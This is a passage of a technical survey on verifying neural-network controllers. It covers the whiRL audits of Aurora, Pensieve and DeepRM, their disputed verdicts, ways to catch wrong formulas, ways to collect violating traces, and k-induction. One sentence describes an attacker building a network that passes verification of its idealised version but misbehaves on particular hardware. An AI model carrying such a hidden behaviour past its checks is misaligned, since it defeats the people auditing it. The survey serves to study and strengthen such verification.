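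Another approach keeps the randomness and searches the tree of possible replies to one prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) always extends the most probable unfinished reply and automatically checks whether each finished reply is acceptable. Suppose finished replies with a total probability of 55% are acceptable, 12% are not, and the remaining 33% are unfinished. The chance of an acceptable reply must then lie between 55% and 88%. These limits are valid whenever the search stops.

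Wadhwa and colleagues classed a prompt as risky if the chance of an acceptable reply was below 90%. They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In a test for toxic language, their search proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method based on random samples, and it ran the model less than a quarter as often. In a test for insecure code, it proved only 1.2 times as many. The replies were at most 32 tokens long, and the tree of possible replies grows quickly with length. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies often don't disclose.

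None of these searches follows an agent that uses tools over many steps. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes how model checkers handle such agents by working on a simplified graph of the agent's possible configurations, either built from recorded plans or written in advance. If the graph is written in advance, the language model can be treated as a component that might choose any available action. This can over-approximate the agent, but many of the resulting traces may be spurious.

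Running the agent itself would avoid that, but the search would have to save and restore the agent's whole working environment, including files and running programs. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), going back to an earlier point often means loading a saved file and restarting the tool from scratch, which takes so much time and memory that agents explore fewer alternatives. It proposes copying a live session instead. *Planarian* (2026) also deals with saving an agent's environment so that the agent can try alternatives and undo mistakes. Both projects are meant for agents exploring options as they work, but an auditor would also need to branch from a saved state. Actions with effects outside the saved environment, such as sending an email, would still need a simulated recipient.

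## An audit of three network controllers

In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues used whiRL to check ten requirements on Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM, and found violations of six. Three years later, another group disputed one of the four favourable results, and whiRL's developers reportedly agreed that they had made a mistake. The audit shows what a short search can find, and how a wrong formula can be mistaken for a proof.

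Every query ran on a single processor thread with 16 gigabytes of memory. The values of k below come from the papers. Eliyahu and colleagues use k to count states, so k = 1 means one decision and no transitions.

### Aurora: sending data over the Internet

Aurora's network reads the last ten values of its three statistics and returns one number. A positive number raises the sending rate, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged. Eliyahu and colleagues wrote four requirements:

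- *eventual change*: on a clear network, Aurora should not keep the same rate forever;
- *eventual increase*: on a clear network, it should raise its rate at some point;
- *immediate decrease*: under heavy packet loss, it should cut its rate at once;
- *eventual decrease*: if heavy packet loss persists, it should cut its rate at some point.

On a clear network, every packet arrives and latency is close to its minimum. Heavy loss means that in each of the ten intervals, Aurora sends at least two packets for every one that arrives. Latency is low in this case too, as happens when a link can store few waiting packets and drops the rest instead of delaying them.

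The search found a violation of eventual increase at k = 2. The network is clear throughout the trace, yet Aurora keeps cutting its rate until it reaches the minimum, then stays there. The state contains statistics about the traffic but not the sending rate, so the same state can recur while the rate keeps falling. The trace is physically plausible, since a link that carries less and less traffic will stay clear. Someone downloading a file over an idle connection would see the transfer become very slow.

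The immediate decrease property failed at k = 1. In the violating state, loss is high and fluctuates from one interval to the next, and Aurora leaves its rate unchanged. This is a single decision, so it doesn't show that Aurora would keep leaving its rate unchanged if the loss continued.

whiRL found no violation of the other two requirements, eventual change up to k = 10 and eventual decrease up to k = 8. Eventual decrease took seconds to check up to k = 3, minutes from 4 to 6, and hours for 7 and 8, and at 9 and 10 the solver reached the 24-hour limit. Each of the other three requirements took only seconds. Eventual decrease was probably slower because it lets the ratio of packets sent to packets received take any value from 2 upwards at each step of the loop, whereas the clear-network requirements fix it at 1.

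The two clear-network verdicts together imply more than either does alone. In a *steady* history, all ten intervals look the same. Such a history can stay exactly as it was when the window moves on by one step, so it is the shortest possible loop. If Aurora's output were zero for any steady clear history, Aurora would be stuck there, and the search for violations of eventual change should have found it. The output of a ReLU network can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero, so Aurora's output must have the same sign for every steady clear history that the requirement covers.

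Which sign? The paper's formula requires the last of the k states to equal an earlier one, so at k = 2 the violating loop must be steady. In that case Aurora cuts its rate on every steady clear network, which is a much broader fault than one odd trace. (The paper's text instead describes a loop of length two as two sets of measurements that alternate. On that reading, the sign remains open.)

### Pensieve: streaming video

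Pensieve chooses the resolution of the next four-second chunk of video. Its network reads:

- the resolution of the last chunk;
- the number of seconds of video in the buffer;
- the download times and throughputs of recent chunks;
- the size of the next chunk at each resolution;
- the number of chunks left.

Eliyahu and colleagues wrote two requirements for Pensieve, each with a deadline. The first is that Pensieve should not choose the lowest resolution every time in good conditions, where each chunk downloads in less time than it takes to play and the buffer holds at least four seconds of video. The second is that it should not keep choosing resolutions above the lowest in poor conditions, where each chunk takes longer to download than to play and the buffer holds only one chunk.

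For good conditions, whiRL found a violation at every k from 2 to 8. Each trace covers a complete video of k + 1 chunks, so the videos last from 12 to 36 seconds. The first chunk arrives at the default resolution, which is the second lowest. Pensieve then requests every remaining chunk at the lowest resolution, even though every download is fast.

For poor conditions, whiRL found no violation over the same range of k. Run times grew from a few seconds at k = 2 to about an hour at k = 8. Amir and colleagues later reported a full proof of this requirement that took about 20 minutes with k = 1.

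The violation may not be serious, because the requirement counts a download of 3.9 seconds as fast. If a chunk at the lowest resolution takes that long, a larger chunk would probably take more than four seconds and start to drain the buffer, so the lowest resolution may be the right choice. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the inputs showed that higher resolutions were possible, but the requirement doesn't guarantee this. An auditor could exclude these slow downloads by lowering the limit, for example to one second, and searching again.

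The traces also involve very short videos. Pensieve takes the number of remaining chunks as an input, so it may behave differently when streaming a full-length film, even at the start.

### DeepRM: scheduling jobs

DeepRM schedules jobs on a computing cluster. Its network takes as input an image that shows how much of each resource is in use, what each job in the queue needs, and how many more jobs are waiting behind the queue. It either starts one of the queued jobs or waits. With two resources and a queue of five jobs, the image has at least 2,400 cells, but the network has only 20 neurons.

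The cluster in the audit had ten units each of processor capacity and memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step, and a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 time steps. All four requirements are safety properties about a single decision (k = 1), and whiRL settled each in several seconds.

| Property | Cluster | Queue | Required action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half in use | five small jobs | start a job | proved |
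| 2 | empty | one large job | start it | violated |
| 3 | full | five small jobs | wait | violated |
| 4 | full | five large jobs | wait | violated |

These verdicts follow the property numbers in the paper's results, but the paper's explanation doesn't match them. Eliyahu and colleagues write that whiRL verified property 1, but describe this as a proof that DeepRM starts a single large job when all resources are free. That description fits property 2, which they have just reported as violated.

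The numbers are more likely to be right than the description. In their summary of these results, Amir and colleagues say that the requirement about small jobs is the one that held. They also found that DeepRM ranks the second job in the queue above waiting, however busy the cluster is. If this is true for both small and large jobs, DeepRM never waits when the queue holds five jobs. It would then satisfy property 1 and violate properties 3 and 4, as in the table. The finding doesn't settle property 2, where the queue holds only one job.

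Settling Property 2 doesn't require a solver. With an empty cluster and one large job, almost the only things that can vary are the job's place in the queue and the number of jobs behind it, so someone could run the network on every combination.

The violations at full load may also matter less than they seem. If the cluster's software rejects a job that doesn't fit and moves on to the next time step, trying to start the job has the same effect as waiting.

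### The auditors' caveats and their explanation

Eliyahu and colleagues advise readers to take the violations "with a grain of salt". Besides the changes to the networks and the omitted override rules, they note that the results depend on how long the networks were trained and on what data. They wanted to show that designers can use whiRL to find out whether a network needs more training or extra rules, and they do not suggest that these systems could never meet the requirements.

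They also guess that Pensieve passed in poor conditions and failed in good ones because its reward heavily penalizes interrupting playback. Training would have taught it to avoid interruptions and given it less reason to use spare bandwidth. They suggest a stronger reward for using the available bandwidth. They extend the guess to Aurora because, in both systems, the properties that held did so from early in training, while Aurora's failures persisted to the end.

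The guess is plausible for Pensieve but fits Aurora less well. If heavy penalties had taught Aurora to avoid packet loss above all, it should cut its rate immediately when half its packets are lost, but it doesn't always. The paper doesn't test the guess directly by changing the reward, retraining the network and repeating the search. The guess also relies on Aurora's favourable verdict on eventual decrease, which is the verdict that was later disputed.

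### Three sets of verdicts on Aurora

Amir and colleagues published whiRL 2.0 in the same year as the original audit. It adds k-induction, which can extend a bounded check to runs of any length. They reported that proving eventual increase took seconds with k = 2, and proving eventual decrease took about four and a half hours with k = 5.

Yang and colleagues then re-encoded all four requirements in their own tool, Reinfier. They agreed with the original audit on three requirements but found that eventual decrease was violated.

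| Requirement | Eliyahu and colleagues | Amir and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual change | no violation up to k = 10 | follows from their proof of eventual increase | proved |
| Eventual increase | violated at k = 2 | proved with k = 2 | violated |
| Immediate decrease | violated at k = 1 | violated at k = 1 | violated |
| Eventual decrease | no violation up to k = 8; timed out at 9 and 10 | proved with k = 5 | violated |

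Two rows contain contradictions, and the one about eventual increase has received less attention. One whiRL paper reports a violation of this requirement and the other reports a proof that it holds, even though the papers share two authors. Yang and colleagues' comparison doesn't show this contradiction because it has a single column for whiRL, which gives the first paper's verdict on eventual increase and the second paper's verdict on eventual decrease.

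The results may conflict because the researchers used a different network or formula the second time, or because they mislabeled the proof. In a talk from October 2021, Amir and colleagues list eventual change and eventual increase as separate requirements. If the published proof was actually of eventual change, it would agree with the original audit, but this is conjecture. Until someone resolves the conflict, the violation deserves more weight than the proof, because anyone with the network can replay a violating trace.

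A little more is known about eventual decrease. Yang and colleagues report that they contacted the whiRL team, which confirmed a mistake in its papers. They attribute the mistake to an incorrect encoding of the property but don't explain what was wrong with the encoding, and the confirmation is second-hand.

The difference in loss ranges can't explain the disagreement. Yang and colleagues capped the loss ratio at 100, a cap the original requirement doesn't include, but narrowing the range can only remove violations.

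Both whiRL papers came out in favour of eventual decrease, but the researchers probably reused their original formula in the second. If they did, k-induction gave them a valid proof of the wrong statement, and the second paper doesn't independently support the first. The four and a half hours of computation would have added no evidence for the requirement they cared about.

### A problem with the correction

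Yang and colleagues' printed formula also needs checking, because it requires that no state repeats, whereas Eliyahu and colleagues' loop search looks for a trace that returns to an earlier state. A counterexample to Yang and colleagues' formula shows that Aurora can go k steps without cutting its rate, but not that it can do so forever.

The difference is greatest at k = 1, where Reinfier begins its search. With only one state there is nothing to repeat, so eventual decrease becomes the same requirement as immediate decrease. All three papers report that Aurora violates immediate decrease. The "violated" verdict on eventual decrease could therefore be that same violation.

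Yang and colleagues' thresholds are consistent with this, since both requirements have the same breakpoint, a loss ratio of 50.11. But the breakpoints could also match because the histories that cause the most trouble are steady. In that case, a single bad decision is also a loop, and Aurora really does violate eventual decrease. The printed formula may also differ from the one the tool used.

The two 2021 verdicts on eventual decrease are therefore no longer safe to rely on. The requirement is probably false, but the published evidence does not show a run in which Aurora never slows down. An easy way to look for one would be to give the network steady histories with minimal latency and loss ratios of 2, 5, 10 and so on up to 50. If the output is zero or positive for any of them, that history is a loop in which Aurora never cuts its rate. An output of zero would be more convincing, because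 on a real link a rising rate would normally change the amount of loss, and the history would not stay steady.

Readers can also compare the encodings. *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021) contains the code and the original experiments, and Eliyahu and colleagues also put theirs online.

### How to catch a wrong formula

Encoding errors are hardest to notice when the verdict is UNSAT, because there is no trace to inspect and it is usually the verdict everyone hoped for. When the verdict is SAT, a person who reads the trace may see that it isn't the failure they had in mind.

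One wrong connective in the query can make an unsafe controller look safe. For the small controller, the query should join the conditions x_0 ≥ 1.4, x_1 ≥ 1.4, and so on up to x_k with "or". If someone writes "and" instead, the formula requires every state to be at least 1.4, including x_0, which is always 0. The solver then returns UNSAT for every k, even though x can reach 1.5 in three steps.

A second solver would not help here, because it would correctly solve the same wrong formula. It is still worth using, since solvers have their own bugs and rounding errors, and Reinfier can pass its queries to several. To catch an encoding error, a second person has to write the formula again from the requirement in words, without looking at the first version, which is essentially how the Aurora mistake came to light. Yang and colleagues conclude that properties need a shorter, more readable notation,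 and they supply one. It should make errors easier to spot, although it did not prevent the odd condition in their own liveness formula.

The auditor should also try the formula on policies for which the right verdict is obvious. For Aurora, the simplest are networks that ignore their input and always return the same number:

| Output | Eventual change | Eventual increase | Immediate decrease | Eventual decrease |
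|---|---|---|---|---|
| always +1 | holds | holds | violated | violated |
| always 0 | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| always −1 | holds | violated | holds | holds |

Each requirement is violated by at least one of these policies and satisfied by at least one other. A formula that is UNSAT for every policy will therefore fail the test, as will one with the sign of the output reversed. The test also catches the mistaken "and" in the small controller's query. If the policy always returns +1, x can reach 1.5 in one step, so a result of UNSAT must be wrong.

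Constant policies can't show whether a liveness formula requires a state to repeat or forbids it, because a policy that never cuts its rate violates both versions. To distinguish them, the auditor needs a policy that sometimes makes the wrong decision but can't make it at every step of a loop. One example returns the newest loss ratio minus the previous one, minus 0.1. This policy fails to cut its rate only when the ratio has just risen by at least 0.1. It therefore violates immediate decrease, but it satisfies eventual decrease because the ratio must return to its starting value in a loop and so can't rise at every step. A formula that searches for loops correctly shows that eventual decrease holds, while one that forbids repeated states reports a false violation.

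## Collecting, confirming and explaining many violating traces

A SAT verdict comes with a single violating trace, which isn't enough to determine whether the policy fails in one situation or many, or whether correcting one failure would leave others in place.

### Excluding what the solver has already found

The usual way to get more traces is a loop:

1. Solve the query.
2. If the verdict is SAT, record the trace.
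3. Add a constraint that excludes this trace and those like it.
4. Solve again, and stop at UNSAT or when time runs out.

Step 3 requires the auditor to define "like it", which determines what counts as a new failure. For the small controller with k = 3, suppose the first trace is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5. If the auditor excludes only that trace, the solver can return 0, 0.5, 1, 1.499, then 0, 0.5, 1, 1.498, and so on forever.

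The auditor can instead exclude a neighbourhood of each recorded trace, by requiring at least one state to differ from the recorded one by r or more. In every violating three-step trace, x_1 lies between 0.4 and 0.5, x_2 between 0.9 and 1, and x_3 between 1.4 and 1.5. With r slightly above 0.1, one exclusion removes all these traces and the loop reports one failure. For the same controller, it reports at least 21 failures with r = 0.01 and at least 20,834 with r = 0.001, because the violating traces fill a volume of 0.1³/6 and each exclusion removes at most (2r)³. Neighbourhoods also slow the search, because each recorded trace adds an "or" over every state variable at every step.

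If the policy chooses from a list of actions, the auditor can exclude the action sequence of each violating trace already found. The taxi's four moves allow about a million sequences of ten, so the search must eventually end. But this method counts the same failure twice if the taxi makes a harmless detour first, and it combines unrelated failures if the same moves lead to violations from different starting cells.

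A third choice is the on/off pattern of the ReLUs. In the mixed-integer encoding, each ReLU has a switch δ_i that is 0 or 1. If the recorded trace has the values v_i, a single linear constraint excludes its pattern:

Σ δ_i (over all i with v_i = 0) + Σ (1 − δ_i) (over all i with v_i = 1) ≥ 1.

Each exclusion requires at least one switch to change. One exclusion may not be enough for the small controller, even though all six neurons are off in every violating three-step trace. When x_2 is exactly 1, the first neuron's input is 0, which fits both "on" and "off", so the solver can return the trace 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 again with that neuron's switch flipped.

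Longer traces have more patterns because x can stay near 1 for several steps, with the first neuron on at some steps and off at others. Ignoring ties, traces that first reach 1.4 at step 4 have two patterns, and traces that first reach it at step 7 have 16. The auditor can reduce the 16 to two by excluding only the pattern of the last decision before the violation.

### Listing whole regions

On/off patterns can also turn one violation into a region of violating inputs. With every ReLU held in its current case, the network is a linear function, and a solver can find all the inputs that share the pattern and the violation. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, used this to list every unsafe region of a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each of which has 270 ReLUs and handles the encounters that follow one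 particular advisory. They checked each decision separately, without unrolling the networks, against a set of actions that an earlier proof had shown to be safe for runs of any length.

The results below are for encounters with an aircraft in level flight, 6 to 40 seconds before a near collision. Rates are in feet per minute.

| Previous advisory | Unsafe regions | Time to first violation | Total time |
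|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | none | – | 21 minutes |
| Do not descend | none | – | 17 minutes |
| Descend at 1,500 | 49,428 | 2 minutes | 5.5 hours |
| Climb at 1,500 | 34,658 | 5 minutes | 5.2 hours |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | 5,360 | 58 minutes | 4.1 hours |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | 11,323 | 22 minutes | 4.9 hours |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | 5,259 | 83 minutes | 3.7 hours |
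| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | 7,846 | 32 minutes | 4.5 hours |

In one violation, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then reverses and calls for a descent at that rate. A near collision follows six seconds later.

The number of regions depends on how finely the ReLUs divide that part of the input space, and some regions may be tiny, so the "descend at 1,500" network is not necessarily nine times as dangerous as the one with 5,259 regions. The two clean results don't cover encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends. Teuber and colleagues partially searched those encounters and found violations for both networks.

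One fault can produce many counterexamples. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), an older study of similar networks, reports 3,957 counterexamples from about 43,000 queries. Many of them lie on the boundary between two advisories, because the network's approximation of that boundary is slightly misplaced. Each query covered one small region, so smaller regions would probably have produced more counterexamples from the same misplaced boundaries.

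### Replaying each trace

A trace counts against the policy only if the real system can produce it. To check this, the auditor puts the simulator in the trace's first state, applies the trace's disturbances in order, lets the deployed network choose the actions, and compares each action and state with the solver's until they differ. If the actions differ first, the deployed network is not computing the function that the solver analysed. If the actions agree but the next states differ, the transition relation is wrong at that point.

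When the model is too permissive, deleting the spurious trace does little good. In the small controller, the engineer allowed disturbances of up to 0.8. If the trace 0, 0.8, 1.6 is deleted, the solver can still find infinitely many similar ones, but correcting the limit to 0.5 removes them all. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) likewise recommend using counterexamples from testing to refine the models used in verification.

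Teuber and colleagues built a check of this kind into their search. Their tool replaces curved boundaries with straight lines, which creates spurious violations. Inside a region where the network is linear, an exact check involves only the network's few inputs, so it is practical to run one for every region. Without these checks, they could not have proved the "do not climb" network safe.

A violation may be real even if its trace fails to replay. A trace that ends exactly at the limit may fall just short of it in the simulator, while a neighbouring trace goes well past. It is therefore better to have the solver find the worst trace than just any violating trace. In the small controller, maximising x_3 gives the trace 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, whose last value exceeds the limit by 0.1.

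### When rounding changes the verdict

Solvers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example with SoftSign, the function x / (1 + |x|), which is a common replacement for sigmoid (S-shaped) functions that take more computation. On real numbers, SoftSign never falls as x rises. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, its output falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when the input rises from 15 to about 15.000003. A proof that SoftSign is monotonic on real numbers therefore doesn't hold for the function the computer runs.

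The drop is only 0.00000006, which is harmless unless a decision depends on a difference that small or later steps amplify the error. The order of additions matters too, because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round differently. *TAO* (2025) notes that this order varies between software and hardware set-ups, so the same network may return slightly different outputs on different machines.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concludes that people should verify the deployed network, which differs mathematically from the theoretical one. An attacker could design a network that passes every check of the theoretical version but misbehaves only on a particular kind of machine. Running the solver at higher precision wouldn't help unless the deployed network also runs at that precision.

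Auditors cannot yet reliably check the deployed code directly. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 neural-network programs with known correct verdicts. On average, the tools were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. Replaying a trace is much easier if the auditor uses the same libraries and hardware as the deployed system and repeats the run a few times.

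The trace 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 doesn't need these precautions, because a computer can store all four numbers exactly and the violation is far larger than any rounding error. A trace that breaks the limit by a ten-millionth needs all of them.

### Finding the cause

After a successful replay, the auditor knows that the policy fails but not why. Shortening the trace is a helpful first step. Suppose a random test of the small controller produces the states 0, 0.2, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5. Runs may start at 0, so the auditor can delete the first three steps and still have a valid violating trace.

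The next step is to vary one quantity at a time. In the shortened trace, all three disturbances are 0.5. The auditor can lower any one of them to 0.4 and the controller still fails, but below 0.4 it doesn't. So all three have to be close to the maximum for the controller to fail. However, changing one quantity at a time can miss the effect of combinations. The controller still fails if one disturbance is lowered to 0.44, but lowering two of them to 0.44 reduces x_3 to 1.38, which prevents the failure.

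For a policy with many inputs, a solver can find which ones a decision depends on. Yang and colleagues let chosen inputs change by a small amount, hold the others fixed, and measure how far the output can move, repeating this for each input. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that frees the inputs one after another, with a new query each time, and uses any counterexamples from earlier queries to narrow later searches.

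An auditor could also use the breakpoint search that Yang and colleagues applied to Aurora's loss threshold to find how large the disturbances must be before the small controller fails. With k = 3, a limit of 0.3 is safe and a limit of 0.5 is not, and repeatedly halving that interval gives a breakpoint of about 0.467. With k = 4, the breakpoint is 0.4. Three disturbances of 0.4 take x to 1.2, the policy pulls it back to 1, and the fourth takes it to 1.4. An auditor who searched only three steps would therefore overestimate what the machine can withstand. Searching beyond four steps doesn't lower the breakpoint further, because x can never exceed 1 by more than one disturbance.

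If a property has several adjustable parameters, Yang and colleagues' algorithm steps through the values of all but one and searches the last one by repeated halving. This can take many solver calls, so to save some, the algorithm moves straight to the parameter value in any violation it finds instead of staying at the midpoint. It also halves an interval only if the verdicts at the two ends differ, so it will miss a failure if the policy is safe at both ends and fails between them.

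### From traces to failure modes

Every violating three-step trace of the small controller has x_2 ≥ 0.9, and the policy outputs 0 there. The auditor can confirm this bound by adding x_2 < 0.9 to the query, which makes it UNSAT. The infinitely many violating traces therefore share one failure mode, in which the policy starts its correction too late.

The UNSAT verdict alone doesn't establish the cause. All the traces also have x_1 ≥ 0.4, and excluding that condition gives UNSAT too, but doing nothing at 0.5 isn't a fault. The auditor has to test the explanation by changing the policy. If the correction starts at c instead of 1, x stays below 1.4 in runs of any length exactly when c < 0.9. Longer traces fit the same explanation. In the trace 0, 0.5, 1, 1.3, 1.5, the policy acts at 1.3 but only brings x back to 1.

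Failure modes are harder to identify in larger systems. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) groups violating traces by the sequence of branches that the control program takes. In this study, the controller is ordinary code and a neural network models the machine, the reverse of the usual arrangement. One test program, a car engine controller, has four branches, so there are 16 possible sequences over two steps and about a million over ten.

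RampoNN excludes the sequences it can prove safe, rather than the violations it has already found. For each partial sequence, it computes bounds on the margin by which the machine meets the requirement. If even the lower bound shows that the requirement is met, it drops that sequence and all its continuations. A guided falsifier then searches the remaining sequences.

Tsujio and colleagues compared RampoNN with three other tools over horizons of 2 to 10 steps, with a three-hour limit per run. A falsifier without guidance found none of the violations that need long sequences before time ran out. A version of RampoNN built on ReLU networks computed bounds too loose to rule out much, and found no violations within the limit. The group's previous tool searched the whole tree of sequences but found only a few violations. RampoNN found the most, and was the only tool to find the engine's deepest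 violations at ten steps. An auditor using any of the other tools could have mistaken the low count for evidence of a safer engine.

A branch sequence can also help a developer find the cause of a violation. In a second test, the car had to stay below 100 miles per hour or keep its engine below 4,300 revolutions per minute. The first version of the code was a single formula, and RampoNN found a violation in 40 seconds. Because the code had only one branch, all violating traces fell into the same group, and grouping them did not help explain the violation. The developer then added a safety mode for speeds above 80. RampoNN found a new violation with five steps in normal mode followed by five in safety mode, which pointed to the switch between modes as a possible cause.

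RampoNN found no violations in a third version after 17 minutes. But the paper prints the same code for this version as for the engine controller in the comparison of tools, and RampoNN did find violations in that controller. The two tests may have used different starting states or horizons.

A neural policy has no readable branches and usually has too many on/off patterns to group failures by, so some researchers cluster failures by similarity instead. *DISEIL* (2026) does this for a robot arm pushing a block into position, and finds three groups. In the first, the block reaches the goal almost upside down. In the second, the arm never makes proper contact, and in the third, it stops with the block at the wrong angle. According to the paper, three is the number of groups the clustering criterion selects most often, not the true number of failure modes, and it changes from one round to the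 next.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) sets a higher standard by requiring a failure mode to explain why its failures happen, rather than just group failures that look alike. One practical test is whether a single change to the policy would remove all the failures in a group. If x ≤ −1.4 were also a bad state, the small controller would have a mirror-image set of failures. The second neuron handles negative deviations, so making the first neuron correct earlier would not remove these failures, and the auditor should list them as a separate mode.

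### Working backwards from a fall

An auditor who already has a failure may want to know how many nearby states lead to it. Continuing the small controller's backward calculation from 1.4 to 0.9 shows that x can reach 1.4 in two steps only from 0.4 or above, and in three steps only from −0.1 or above, a range that includes the starting state.

Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, did this for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. They ran its controller 50 times. The robot fell in eight runs, and they analysed five of those falls. For each fall, they took the logged state at each of the 20 preceding steps, up to a second before the fall, and drew a box around each state. They then computed two sets of states within each box. Every state in the inner set leads to a fall, and no state outside the outer set does. States between the two remain undecided. Using two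 box sizes, they ran 200 searches, which took 12.4 hours on graphics processors.

The share of the box that leads to a fall is more informative than a count of traces, because it shows whether the robot fell from one unlucky state or would have fallen from almost anywhere nearby. But the proofs hold only for a linear approximation of the simulator, and that approximation sometimes seems poor. For one of the five falls, the path on which Albool and Shoukry based the approximation strays from the logged states by up to 1.6 times the half-width of the smaller box, compared with at most 0.04 times for the others. Some computed states also reach values of around a million, which are impossible for a robot. Albool and Shoukry replayed states from the inner sets in the full simulator, but they don't report how many led to a fall. An auditor should therefore treat the inner sets as lists of promising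 states to replay.

The method also needs a fall to start from. This robot fell in 16% of ordinary runs, so falls were easy to find. If a failure happened only once in 100,000 runs, a solver or a guided search would have to find it first.

### When to stop collecting

If the loop ends with UNSAT, every violating trace of up to k steps in the model falls under one of the exclusions. A wide exclusion may still hide a second failure mode, so the auditor can search inside each excluded neighbourhood for violations that don't meet the known mode's condition.

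More often, time runs out first. An auditor may then want to stop once every new trace belongs to a known mode. This has a statistical basis when the failures come from random runs. If n independent failures all belong to known modes, with 95% confidence any unseen modes account for less than about 3/n of all failures. *Failing Forward* (2026) sorted 424 failed episodes of a robot task by root cause. Most were failed grasps, and the rarer causes included choosing the wrong object and letting go too early. By this rule, causes that never appeared in the 424 episodes probably make up less than about 0.7% of failures under the same conditions.

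The rule doesn't apply to traces from a solver, because a solver returns whichever solutions it reaches first, and hundreds may come from the same part of the state space. Guided attacks can also miss counterexamples. *SoundnessBench* (2024) planted counterexamples in networks during training, then tried to find them with strong attacks. In 22 of the 26 networks, at least seven planted counterexamples escaped every attack, mostly because they lay very close to the decision boundary. Diverse inputs and high neuron coverage (the share of neurons that the tests activate) also provide limited evidence about the safety of the whole system, according to Zheng and colleagues.

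The strongest reason to stop is an UNSAT result after the auditor has excluded the conditions of all known modes at once, as with x_2 < 0.9 above. If the solver can't solve that query, the auditor can at least report each mode separately, with its shortest confirmed trace, its breakpoints and an estimate of how often it occurs. That estimate has to come from simulation or records of real use, because the number of violating traces doesn't show how likely they are. The small controller has infinitely many violating traces whether its disturbances are usually close to 0.5 or almost never above 0.1.

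## What follows when no violating trace is found

A search can end in four ways without finding a violating trace, and only one of them shows that the policy never fails in the model.

| Outcome | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| UNSAT with bound k | the model has no violating trace of k transitions or fewer | every later step |
| Timeout | nothing about this k | whether a violating trace exists |
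| "Unknown" from an approximate method | the method's bounds are too loose to rule out a violation | whether a violating trace exists |
| Proof for all lengths | the model has no violating trace at all | whether the model and the formula are right |

For the small controller, k = 2 gives UNSAT and k = 3 gives the violating trace 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5. An auditor who stopped at k = 2 would correctly conclude that there is no violation within two steps, but would miss the one at step 3.

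A timeout depends on the solver as much as on the policy. In the Lunar Lander tests, the older method timed out at six steps on a question that the newer one answered in 72 seconds. Hours of searching without finding a violation are weak evidence that the policy is safe, because a solver does not sample traces evenly and may have spent all that time in a part of the state space that contains no violations.

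"Unknown" usually means that an over-approximation overlaps the bad states, as when plain ranges allowed x_4 to reach 2.5 although it never exceeds 1.5. Some tools use the word more broadly. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, α,β-CROWN also returns an inconclusive result when it runs out of time, so an auditor has to check which happened.

People sometimes support an UNSAT verdict with longer test runs. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) trains controllers whose safety it can verify for K steps, and reports no safety violations far beyond K. This is encouraging, but the evidence for the later steps comes only from testing.

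### Proving a property by k-induction

*k-induction* extends a bounded check to runs of any length with two queries. The *base case* asks whether any of the first k states of a run can be bad, which is the usual bounded search with k − 1 transitions. The *step case* asks whether k good states in a row, starting anywhere, can be followed by a bad one:

¬B(x_0) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(x_{k−1}) ∧ T(x_0, x_1) ∧ … ∧ T(x_{k−1}, x_k) ∧ B(x_k).

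The initial condition I does not appear in this formula. If both queries are UNSAT, the property holds at every step of every run. To see why, suppose some run reaches a bad state, and take the first one. By the base case, it is not among the first k states, so at least k good states come before it. The last k of those, followed by the bad state, would satisfy the step query, contradicting the fact that it is UNSAT.

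The small controller breaks the requirement x < 1.4, but it satisfies the weaker requirement x < 1.6, which induction with k = 1 proves. The base case holds because x_0 = 0. In the step case, the policy brings any state above 1 to 1 and any state below −1 to −1, and leaves all others unchanged. The disturbance then adds at most 0.5, so the next state is at most 1.5 and the step query is UNSAT. This proof covers runs of any length with a single copy of the network, while propagating plain ranges from the start gave an upper bound of 8.5 by the sixth step.

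With the original limit of 1.4, the step query is SAT for every k, because the solver can keep x at 1 for any number of steps and then add a disturbance of 0.5.

Amir and colleagues use a similar query for liveness. It asks whether k states in a row, starting anywhere, can all fail to be good:

T(x_1, x_2) ∧ … ∧ T(x_{k−1}, x_k) ∧ ¬G(x_1) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(x_k).

If the query over k states is UNSAT, every run visits a good state at least once in every k consecutive states. This is stronger than liveness, which sets no deadline. The method therefore can't prove a policy correct if it satisfies liveness but can take arbitrarily long to reach a good state.

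### When the step case fails

A solution to the step query is not necessarily a failure of the system, because it may start in a state that no run reaches. Suppose x must never change by more than 1.2 in one step. (To check this, the state has to include the previous value of x.) The small controller satisfies the requirement, since x stays between −1.5 and 1.5 and never changes by more than 1. But with k = 1, the solver can start at x = 5, and the policy then brings x down to 1. With k = 2, the second good state is the result of a step, so it lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and the next change is at most 1. The step query is then UNSAT, and the base case holds too.

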